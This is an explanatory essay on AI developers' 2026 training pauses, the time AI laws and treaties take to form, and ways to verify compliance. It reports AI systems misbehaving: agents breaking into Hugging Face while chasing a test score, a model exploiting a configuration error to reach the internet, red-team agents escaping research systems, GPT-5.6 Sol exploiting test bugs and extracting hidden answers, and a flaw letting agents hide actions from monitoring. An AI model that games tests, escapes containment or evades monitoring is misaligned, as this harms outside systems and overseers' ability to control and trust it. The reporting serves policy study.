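No treaty limited AI development in 2026, but several companies slowed parts of their work anyway. Their conduct is the most direct evidence we have on whether restraint puts a developer at a disadvantage in an AI race. A pause is a good test of this only if the developer gave up something valuable, a close rival kept going, and enough time has passed to see who gained.

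### From a promise to a condition

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, but no leading developer agreed to stop. Elon Musk, one of the signatories, announced a new AI company that July. Since nobody tried the pause, we can't learn from the episode what would have happened to a company that did.

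Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the models of that year were too weak to teach researchers much about *alignment*, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Later in 2023, Anthropic committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause, alone if necessary, when its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to the news site Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This matched the position Amodei and Demis Hassabis had taken in Davos a month earlier, when both supported a pause if every competitor joined.

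By June, Anthropic had said explicitly that it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Lawfare. OpenAI instead argued that week that democratic governments should set the rules, not private companies acting alone, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

There is a good argument for pledging to stop only if rivals do too, since a company that is level with its rivals reduces the risk only slightly by stopping alone. But such a pledge requires nothing of the company until everyone else moves. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, recalls its author's conclusion in June that Anthropic would never have to keep the pledge because at least one rival would always refuse.

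### What stopped in the summer of 2026?

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Amodei said nobody had asked them to attack it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he said the breach had forced the company to pause its training.

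OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused part of its *reinforcement learning* for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests, though less seriously, and Anthropic suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

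Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared that August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when nobody may overtake. He admitted that the comparison was imperfect because the developers had no formal agreement. Musk's company released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, while OpenAI's largest run was still on hold.

OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security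 concerns*.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into this pause. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

OpenAI did not disclose until 23 October that it had resumed training. A rival that paused when OpenAI did, and waited for that announcement before resuming, would have stopped for 33 days, while OpenAI stopped for only 11. This is a small example of why the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model need to observe each other quickly.

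Meta also held back a model from its Muse series over safety and security concerns. Mark Zuckerberg mentioned this in September while implying that AI companies did not need to slow down together.

Some delays were involuntary. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and that the government had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These orders affected both leading companies within about two months, so each gained less from the other's delay than it would have if only one had stopped.

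OpenAI's two pauses are weak evidence about cooperation in the sense used here, because it might have paused even without competitors. Its agents were attacking outsiders and escaping its control, so stopping may have been its best option. A chemical company that shuts down a leaking plant is likewise mostly protecting itself.

### What did the employees and Amodei ask for?

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The number of signatories later rose from 1,171 to 1,386. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, and signing did not commit anyone to do so.

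Their comments differ somewhat on what should come first. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. *Pacing the Frontier* later carried a comment from Ilya Sutskever, who thought that pacing would work only if it was international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

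Critics accused the signatories of seeking rules that favour their own companies, showing off their virtue and being naive about China. They also asked why the industry needed Washington to stop work that it could stop itself, as The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported. A company in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely ask for a rule while it keeps racing, but that answers the critics' question only for work that would put the company at a disadvantage if it stopped alone. The summer's pauses suggest that some work can stop for two weeks without disaster.

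Amodei went further in his essay of 12 September, giving two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and he feared that in 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be able to take over the entire internet. He defined pacing as taking enough time to align and safeguard each model, with outsiders confirming this, and said it did not mean halting progress. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

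His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments. Third, those governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.

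Altman called the first step a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Musk and Hassabis also supported the essay. President Trump rejected a slowdown. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei's plan required help from both governments, and the companies that agreed with him therefore lacked support they needed.

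Agreement was also easiest where it required the least sacrifice, and no company had to delay a model's release or slow its training to praise the essay.

### Whose interests would a slowdown serve?

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that regulating frontier developers would let the leading companies write the rules and keep everyone else out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his further objection that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

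Small companies would escape rules that apply only to frontier models, but would have to comply once they caught up. A shared limit on the pace of development could also keep the current leader ahead, because followers couldn't move faster than the leader. The Soviet Union had a similar objection to the Baruch Plan. A leading company can make its support for such rules more believable by accepting ones that would bind it just as tightly if it fell behind.

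American antitrust law is a separate obstacle because it restricts agreements between competitors, and an agreement to develop products more slowly can resemble an agreement to keep prices high. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an investigation may deter companies even from clearly beneficial joint safety testing and information sharing. Lawfare considers a coordinated pause the hardest case, because it may be both the most valuable kind of safety cooperation and the most exposed to legal challenge.

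But companies can also use the law as an excuse. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Antitrust law does not stop a company from testing its own models for longer or giving evaluators access to them. The legal risk comes mainly from promising to do so only if a rival does too, which is the kind of promise Anthropic made in June.

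### Did the companies let evaluators in?

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, the organisation Amodei had named in his essay. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly object to. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports these terms and adds that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

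Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical risks, needs approval before it publishes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators own no shares in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators, so an evaluator that wants to be chosen again has a reason to be lenient.

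OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI calls them a first phase, so it may still keep the promise in full. For now, this is the clearest case of a leading developer doing less than it said it would after a rival acted first.

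METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review of OpenAI had found several weaknesses despite limited access, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

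METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI. Rivals had no other independent source for this. The estimate could help them check compliance with a future agreement, but without an agreement, learning that Anthropic is accelerating also gives them a reason to hurry.

OpenAI has since published its own measurement, the *perplexity* of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI called on other companies to publish the same figures and proposed perplexity as a measure for pacing.

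### Anthropic delays a model alone

The clearest test came on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed the *pretraining* of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a large model. Amodei said Anthropic wanted better alignment and protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He said he would extend the delay if the work was not good enough by January.

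Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse more reliably. It promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it to research more capable successors. Amodei wants Congress to make all frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

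The median leader on Epoch AI's index stayed in first place for seven weeks, only slightly longer than Anthropic's six-week delay. If METR's estimate of doubled speed applied to all of Anthropic's work, those six weeks would equal twelve weeks of progress at the previous year's pace. The actual loss is less than that because Anthropic continued its smaller experiments, which Amodei said would make up for part of the delay.

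Anthropic's rivals kept releasing models in the meantime. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence. They cited OpenAI's September pause as a sacrifice the company had already made.

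None of this broke an agreement, because no agreement existed. Hassabis had supported a pause only if every competitor joined, which never happened. Anthropic itself released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before it went public.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training or can tell when the work is good enough for training to begin. METR's staff might be able to check some of this from inside. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Tech Trenches accepts that something was probably delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

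### Did restraint cost them anything?

| Developer | What it held back | When, in 2026 | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of Mythos | February to June | First on Epoch AI's index in November |
| OpenAI | Part of its training, including its largest planned run | Until 28 August | Tied for first on that index in October |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Second on Artificial Analysis' index in November |
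| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | From November to at least January 2027 | Not yet visible |

No developer in the table fell out of the leading group, but Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos. According to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Both companies have an interest in describing their sacrifices as large, and neither gave a figure that outsiders could check.

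The share price is also weak evidence of how investors judged the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced it, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But some funds had to buy the shares because MSCI, a company that compiles stock market indexes, was adding them to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Investors may also have learned of the delay from the prospectus a month earlier.

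The clearest financial difference between the two companies is in their stock market listings. OpenAI said in September that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, and Anthropic raised about $81 billion in November. The difference could be a penalty for OpenAI's restraint or, equally, for the security failures that made it stop, and one comparison can't show which.

The latest delay will hurt Anthropic most in the weeks when the postponed model would otherwise have come out. If a rival releases something better in those weeks, Anthropic may lose customers, even though it lost none in December. The earlier cases were mostly short pauses in a race where the lead changes every few weeks. They suggest that a leading developer can recover from such a pause, but provide little evidence about a race in which one company's lead has begun to sustain itself.

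A leading developer that slows down may also lose less ground than it seems to, because its followers depend on it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans. When American companies hold back their models, Chinese developers have less to learn from. This is less reassuring for Anthropic when its rivals are Google and OpenAI, which can make advances of their own. Giving up computing power may also set a company back only slightly. If each step in capability takes ten times as much computing power as the last, a company that gives up half of its computing power loses only 0.3 of a step.

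Amodei argues that restraint can even benefit a company. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". The spread of evaluators from Anthropic to OpenAI fits his account, though OpenAI adopted a weaker version. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that stays ahead to set a good example also makes its rivals race harder. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice just to get the job.

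Self-interest could explain much of the restraint without any such race. Better protection against theft keeps Anthropic's most valuable property from its rivals. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, and any that suffered damage might sue. A company about to sell shares also gains from looking responsible to investors, although the risk of losing its lead would frighten them.

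These motives would lead to the same behaviour as concern for everyone's safety as long as the pauses are short and developers lose little by them. The behaviour would differ if Anthropic's safety work were still unfinished in January and a rival were about to overtake the company. If Anthropic extended the delay then, it would be risking its lead for the sake of safety, and the following months would show whether it lost ground as a result.

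## How long do AI institutions need, and how long do they have?

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, but AI laws have taken one to five years. People first have to recognise a problem, negotiate rules and give them legal force. Someone then has to check that developers follow the rules and punish those who don't. Developers can defect without a penalty until this enforcement works, so the date it starts matters more than the date leaders sign the rules.

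### How long has each stage taken?

In the table, a dash means that the stage has not happened or has no public date.

| | Bill or talks begin | Agreement | Legal force | First checks | Power to punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | December 2023 | August 2024 | August 2026 | August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026, through company reports | January 2026 |
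| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027, through company reports | January 2027 |
| British and American AI safety institutes | April 2023 | November 2023 | – | November 2024 | – |
| White House accord | – | September 2026 | – | Due from December 2026 | – |
| US–China incident channel | May 2024 | September 2026 | – | – | – |

The European Commission described the risks of AI in a white paper in February 2020 and proposed a law 14 months later. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, so legislators added them during the negotiations. Developers got a year to prepare after the law took effect, and the Commission had to wait another year before it could demand information from them or fine them. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

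The American states moved faster, partly because they asked for less. California and New York mainly require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. But California's 12 months leaves out the time spent on an earlier, stricter bill, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. Counting from the introduction of that bill, California took 23 months.

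Britain announced a taskforce on AI models in April 2023 and turned it into a safety institute that November, when the United States announced its own. A year later the two institutes published their first joint report on a model they had tested before its release. They moved this quickly because they needed no new law, but without one they could test only what developers chose to show them.

### What became of the accord and the US–China channel?

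On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes a one-page document that calls for internal controls, an internal safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee that tracks repairs. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Even a voluntary promise may have some legal effect. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that such promises can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that did not sign.

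Officials and the companies met again on 3 December and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. The accord went from signature to a timetable in about nine weeks, much faster than any of the laws. Its weak point is that the companies hire their own auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, though she runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them.

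The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, then let them lapse for two years. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments announcing this in nearly the same words. But the effect of the channel depends on details. The investor Stephen Wu, in comments to the news agency AFP that appear in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked who would staff the channel on each side and whether the text defined an "incident", which could be a stolen model, a break-in that uses AI or a market crash.

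The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Three days before the meeting, the US had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

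So the only limit on AI that these talks had produced by early December was the unwritten one on military operations, which would not slow AI development. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reported.

A hotline needn't take long to build. Washington and Moscow signed an agreement for theirs in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and opened it ten weeks later. Getting the other side to answer can be harder. When the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. This is a good reason to start with routine conversations, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) recommend in *Before the first AI crisis*.

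### How fast is AI improving?

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In 2025 METR found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recently it has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In May 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the doubling time for cybersecurity tasks was less than five months.

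These measurements leave out much of what researchers do, because METR's original tasks are mostly ones that a computer can mark. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that one of these tasks required models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

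Models also cheat on tests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test and once extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

Companies' own work offers another measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents finish real research tasks without help:

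| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could handle at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. They still failed most of the time, even on tasks that would take a person an afternoon. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

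Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a more sceptical conclusion from OpenAI's data. He finds that the length of tasks agents complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Both readings can be right, because an agent that succeeds half the time is useful if someone can quickly check its work and try again, but replacing a researcher takes much more reliability.

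### When might AI research be automated?

The fastest forecasts rely heavily on one report. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before has a wide range. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, so a year of progress at the old pace would take between four and nine months. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very unsure of that figure too. It saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion.

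Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project says in Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* that he is very worried humanity could lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. OpenAI's own, less extreme target is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 15 months from now.

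The slow forecasts start from what agents fail to do. If choosing research directions depends on judgement, and judgement is hard to train because nobody can score it quickly, people will remain the bottleneck even as coding gets faster. METR's failed evaluation designs support this view. METR's measurements at Anthropic count against it, because they cover the company's overall progress, including the effects of its people and bottlenecks. However, those measurements rely on an index of easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate the gain.

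### A time budget

If the time horizon doubles every *D* months, it doubles *N*/*D* times during a stage that lasts *N* months. The table gives the number of doublings, at the recent and older paces, for the delays above and for the four years that the arms treaties discussed earlier typically took from serious talks to signature.

| Stage | Months | Doublings, if one takes 7 months | Doublings, if one takes 4 months |
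|---|---|---|---|
| EU: proposal to political agreement | 32 | 4.6 | 8 |
| EU: agreement to legal force | 8 | 1.1 | 2 |
| EU: legal force to enforcement powers | 24 | 3.4 | 6 |
| New York: bill to signature | 9 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| New York: signature to legal force | 13 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| US–China: first talks to agreement on a channel | 28 | 4 | 7 |
| White House accord: signature to minimum standards | 4 | 0.6 | 1 |
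| Arms treaty: serious talks to signature | 48 | 6.9 | 12 |

A legislator who introduces a bill like New York's has to write rules for systems that nobody has used yet. Suppose the best model can do an eight-hour task on the day the bill is introduced. When the law takes effect 22 months later, the best model can do a task of about 70 hours at the slower pace, or 360 hours (nine working weeks) at the faster one.

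To estimate whether an institution will form in time, we need the hazard rate of events that would make it too late, such as a disaster or a decisive strategic advantage. We can't infer this rate from doublings. If the rate is constant and the first such event takes *M* months on average, an institution that needs *N* months forms in time with probability *e*^(−*N*/*M*).

| Time the institution needs | Window of 1 year on average | 2 years | 10 years |
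|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (the accord's first standards) | 72% | 85% | 97% |
| 22 months (New York) | 16% | 40% | 83% |
| 64 months (EU) | 0.5% | 7% | 59% |

Only the ratio of *N* to *M* matters, so halving the time an institution needs helps as much as doubling the average window. A six-week pause by every developer would raise New York's chance in the two-year column only from 40 to 43 percent, even if the window could not close during the pause. An extra year, the lower end of what Amodei hopes pacing could gain, would raise it to 66 percent.

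The formula doesn't account for institutions working faster when people are frightened. It also treats all institutions as equally useful once they exist, even though the quickest one in the table, the accord, can't punish anybody.

### What could inspectors check?

Even a law that passes in time needs a way to verify compliance. Roussel and colleagues describe the lack of verification as a practical obstacle to a moratorium on superintelligence, even where both states would gain from one. Most verification proposals start with chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of them and very few companies can make them.

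A register could begin at the factory, with a serial number for every chip and a record of every sale. Inspectors would then ask owners to show them a random sample of their registered chips. If a state has secretly moved a share *f* of its registered chips, a sample of *n* will include at least one missing chip with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. When 1 percent are missing, checking 300 chips gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, even if the state owns a million. Nvidia has already built one part of such a system, software that estimates a chip's location from how long its signals take to arrive, but customers can choose not to install it.

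But sampling can't find chips that never entered the register. A register also doesn't show who is using a chip. Chinese companies could rent computing power in other countries' data centres, which the American rules of 16 November try to restrict.

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need huge amounts of electricity and cooling. Satellites can find them, and inspectors could count the chips, but they lack permission to enter. Smaller sites would be easier to conceal, and a developer could split a training run among several of them.

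Checking what the chips are doing is the hardest part. In a method Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer later gives a record of the whole run to inspectors, who rerun a few randomly chosen stretches and check whether the snapshots match. A false record would usually fail this check. But the inspectors need access to the model and its training data, which are the developer's most valuable secrets, so they would have to work on a sealed computer that both sides trust. Nobody has shown that such a computer would withstand an attack by a determined state.

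In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices, and programmes for whistleblowers. They conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the tools still have to be built or tested against attack. Even if each layer had only a 30 percent chance of catching a breach, six layers that failed independently would together have an 88 percent chance. A state that corrupts the inspectors could defeat several layers at once, so the real figure would be lower.

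The most advanced verification in use today places outside assessors inside AI companies, and their experience shows how hard it is to inform rivals while protecting secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and a rival government might not. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off between transparency and secrecy in arms control.

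Limits on computing power also become less effective over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, if negotiators take two years to agree on a cap, a developer that obeys it can reach a level of performance that would have required eight times as much computing power when the talks began.

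### Could institutions be ready sooner?

Governments could negotiate limits before they need them. The United States and China might agree now to stop their largest training runs if a particular event occurs, and test the inspections before the limit takes effect. Neither would give up anything today, and neither would know which of them would be ahead when the limit took effect, so fair terms might be easier to find.

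It is hard to decide whether the event has occurred. Suppose two states had agreed to stop once AI doubled the speed of AI research. On Anthropic's index, METR's estimate was 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so one state could say that the threshold had been reached and the other could disagree. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that it seemed to her to have been crossed already. A simpler trigger, such as an AI agent breaking into another country's power grid, would leave less to argue about but might come too late. Whichever state is ahead at the time will also have the strongest reason to deny that the event has occurred.

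Governments could also save time by giving legal powers to existing bodies instead of building new agencies. The safety institutes already test models, and the accord's auditors should be at work in 2027. Using such bodies would not have shortened the EU's 32 months of negotiation, but staff with testing experience might have made a two-year wait for enforcement unnecessary. However, these bodies depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine, and the habits this creates may persist after the law changes.

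AI might speed up negotiation. Each side could explain its aims to an AI delegate, and a neutral AI mediator could use confidential information from both sides to look for a deal that neither would have dared to propose. A 2024 study by Google DeepMind researchers provides some evidence that AI can help people agree. Groups in Britain preferred an AI mediator's summaries of their common ground to those that human mediators wrote. A similar system could inspect a data centre and report only whether the owner had complied, which would make it easier to check compliance without revealing secrets.

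Rivals would need to be sure that nobody had tampered with the mediator, and that level of security doesn't exist yet. Even an honest mediator can't remove every reason for rivals to bluff about what they would accept. The same tools could also help companies fix prices or plotters organise a coup. Faster negotiation shortens only some stages of the process. If AI had halved the EU's negotiating time, the process would still have taken 48 months, down from 64, because the rest of the time went on formal adoption and waiting periods.

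### Could the threat of sabotage replace an agreement?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states may not need a treaty to restrain each other. If one state tries to gain control through superintelligence, its rivals can sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if these fail, by bombing its data centres. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the leading AI powers are already in this situation, since data centres are vulnerable and no state would accept a rival's dominance.

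This would save nearly all the time in the budget, because a threat needs no ratification. But the threat would have to be reliable. Under the earlier condition for an outright win, a player who values dominance at 9 a year is tempted to defect when its chance of success is above 25 percent. If secret projects would otherwise be certain to succeed, rivals must stop at least three out of four of them. A rival that detects 80 percent of these projects in time must then successfully sabotage about 94 percent of those it detects.

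Detection is the main difficulty. A project that is about to produce superintelligence may look like any other large training run, whereas a bomber or a missile launch is easy to recognise. A state could therefore act too late if it waits for proof, or start a war over an ordinary commercial model if it acts on suspicion. States that expect sabotage will also hide and bury their data centres, which can make verification harder. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that states make their red lines clear and keep data centres away from cities. Both ideas would reduce the risk of escalation, but agreeing on red lines requires the kind of negotiation that sabotage was supposed to replace.

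### What if there is plenty of time?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the whole time budget should be based on how quickly people put AI to use, not on how quickly the technology advances. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes advances in AI methods from the products that companies build with them, and both from *diffusion*, the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. Factories needed about forty years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers. Diffusion is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. A widely used program for predicting sepsis in hospitals missed two-thirds of cases, which gives hospitals reason to be careful with the next one.

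If this is right, AI will transform the economy over decades, and a law that takes five years is quick enough. A developer that races ahead would gain less than it hopes, since a better model brings no lasting power until others have learned to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer policies that make society more resilient, and warn that emergency limits on who may build AI could concentrate power in a few hands. The models' poor results on METR's open-ended tests fit their view, and Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised by them, Newsroom America reports.

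Their argument works best for harms that depend on customers adopting AI. An employer needs time to replace its staff, and regulators can watch as it tries. But a company that uses its own AI to do AI research doesn't have to wait for customers, and OpenAI's researchers adopted coding agents in much less than forty years. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need anyone to adopt them either. AI may spread slowly through most of the economy but quickly inside a few laboratories, where New York's law will rely on the developers' own reports.
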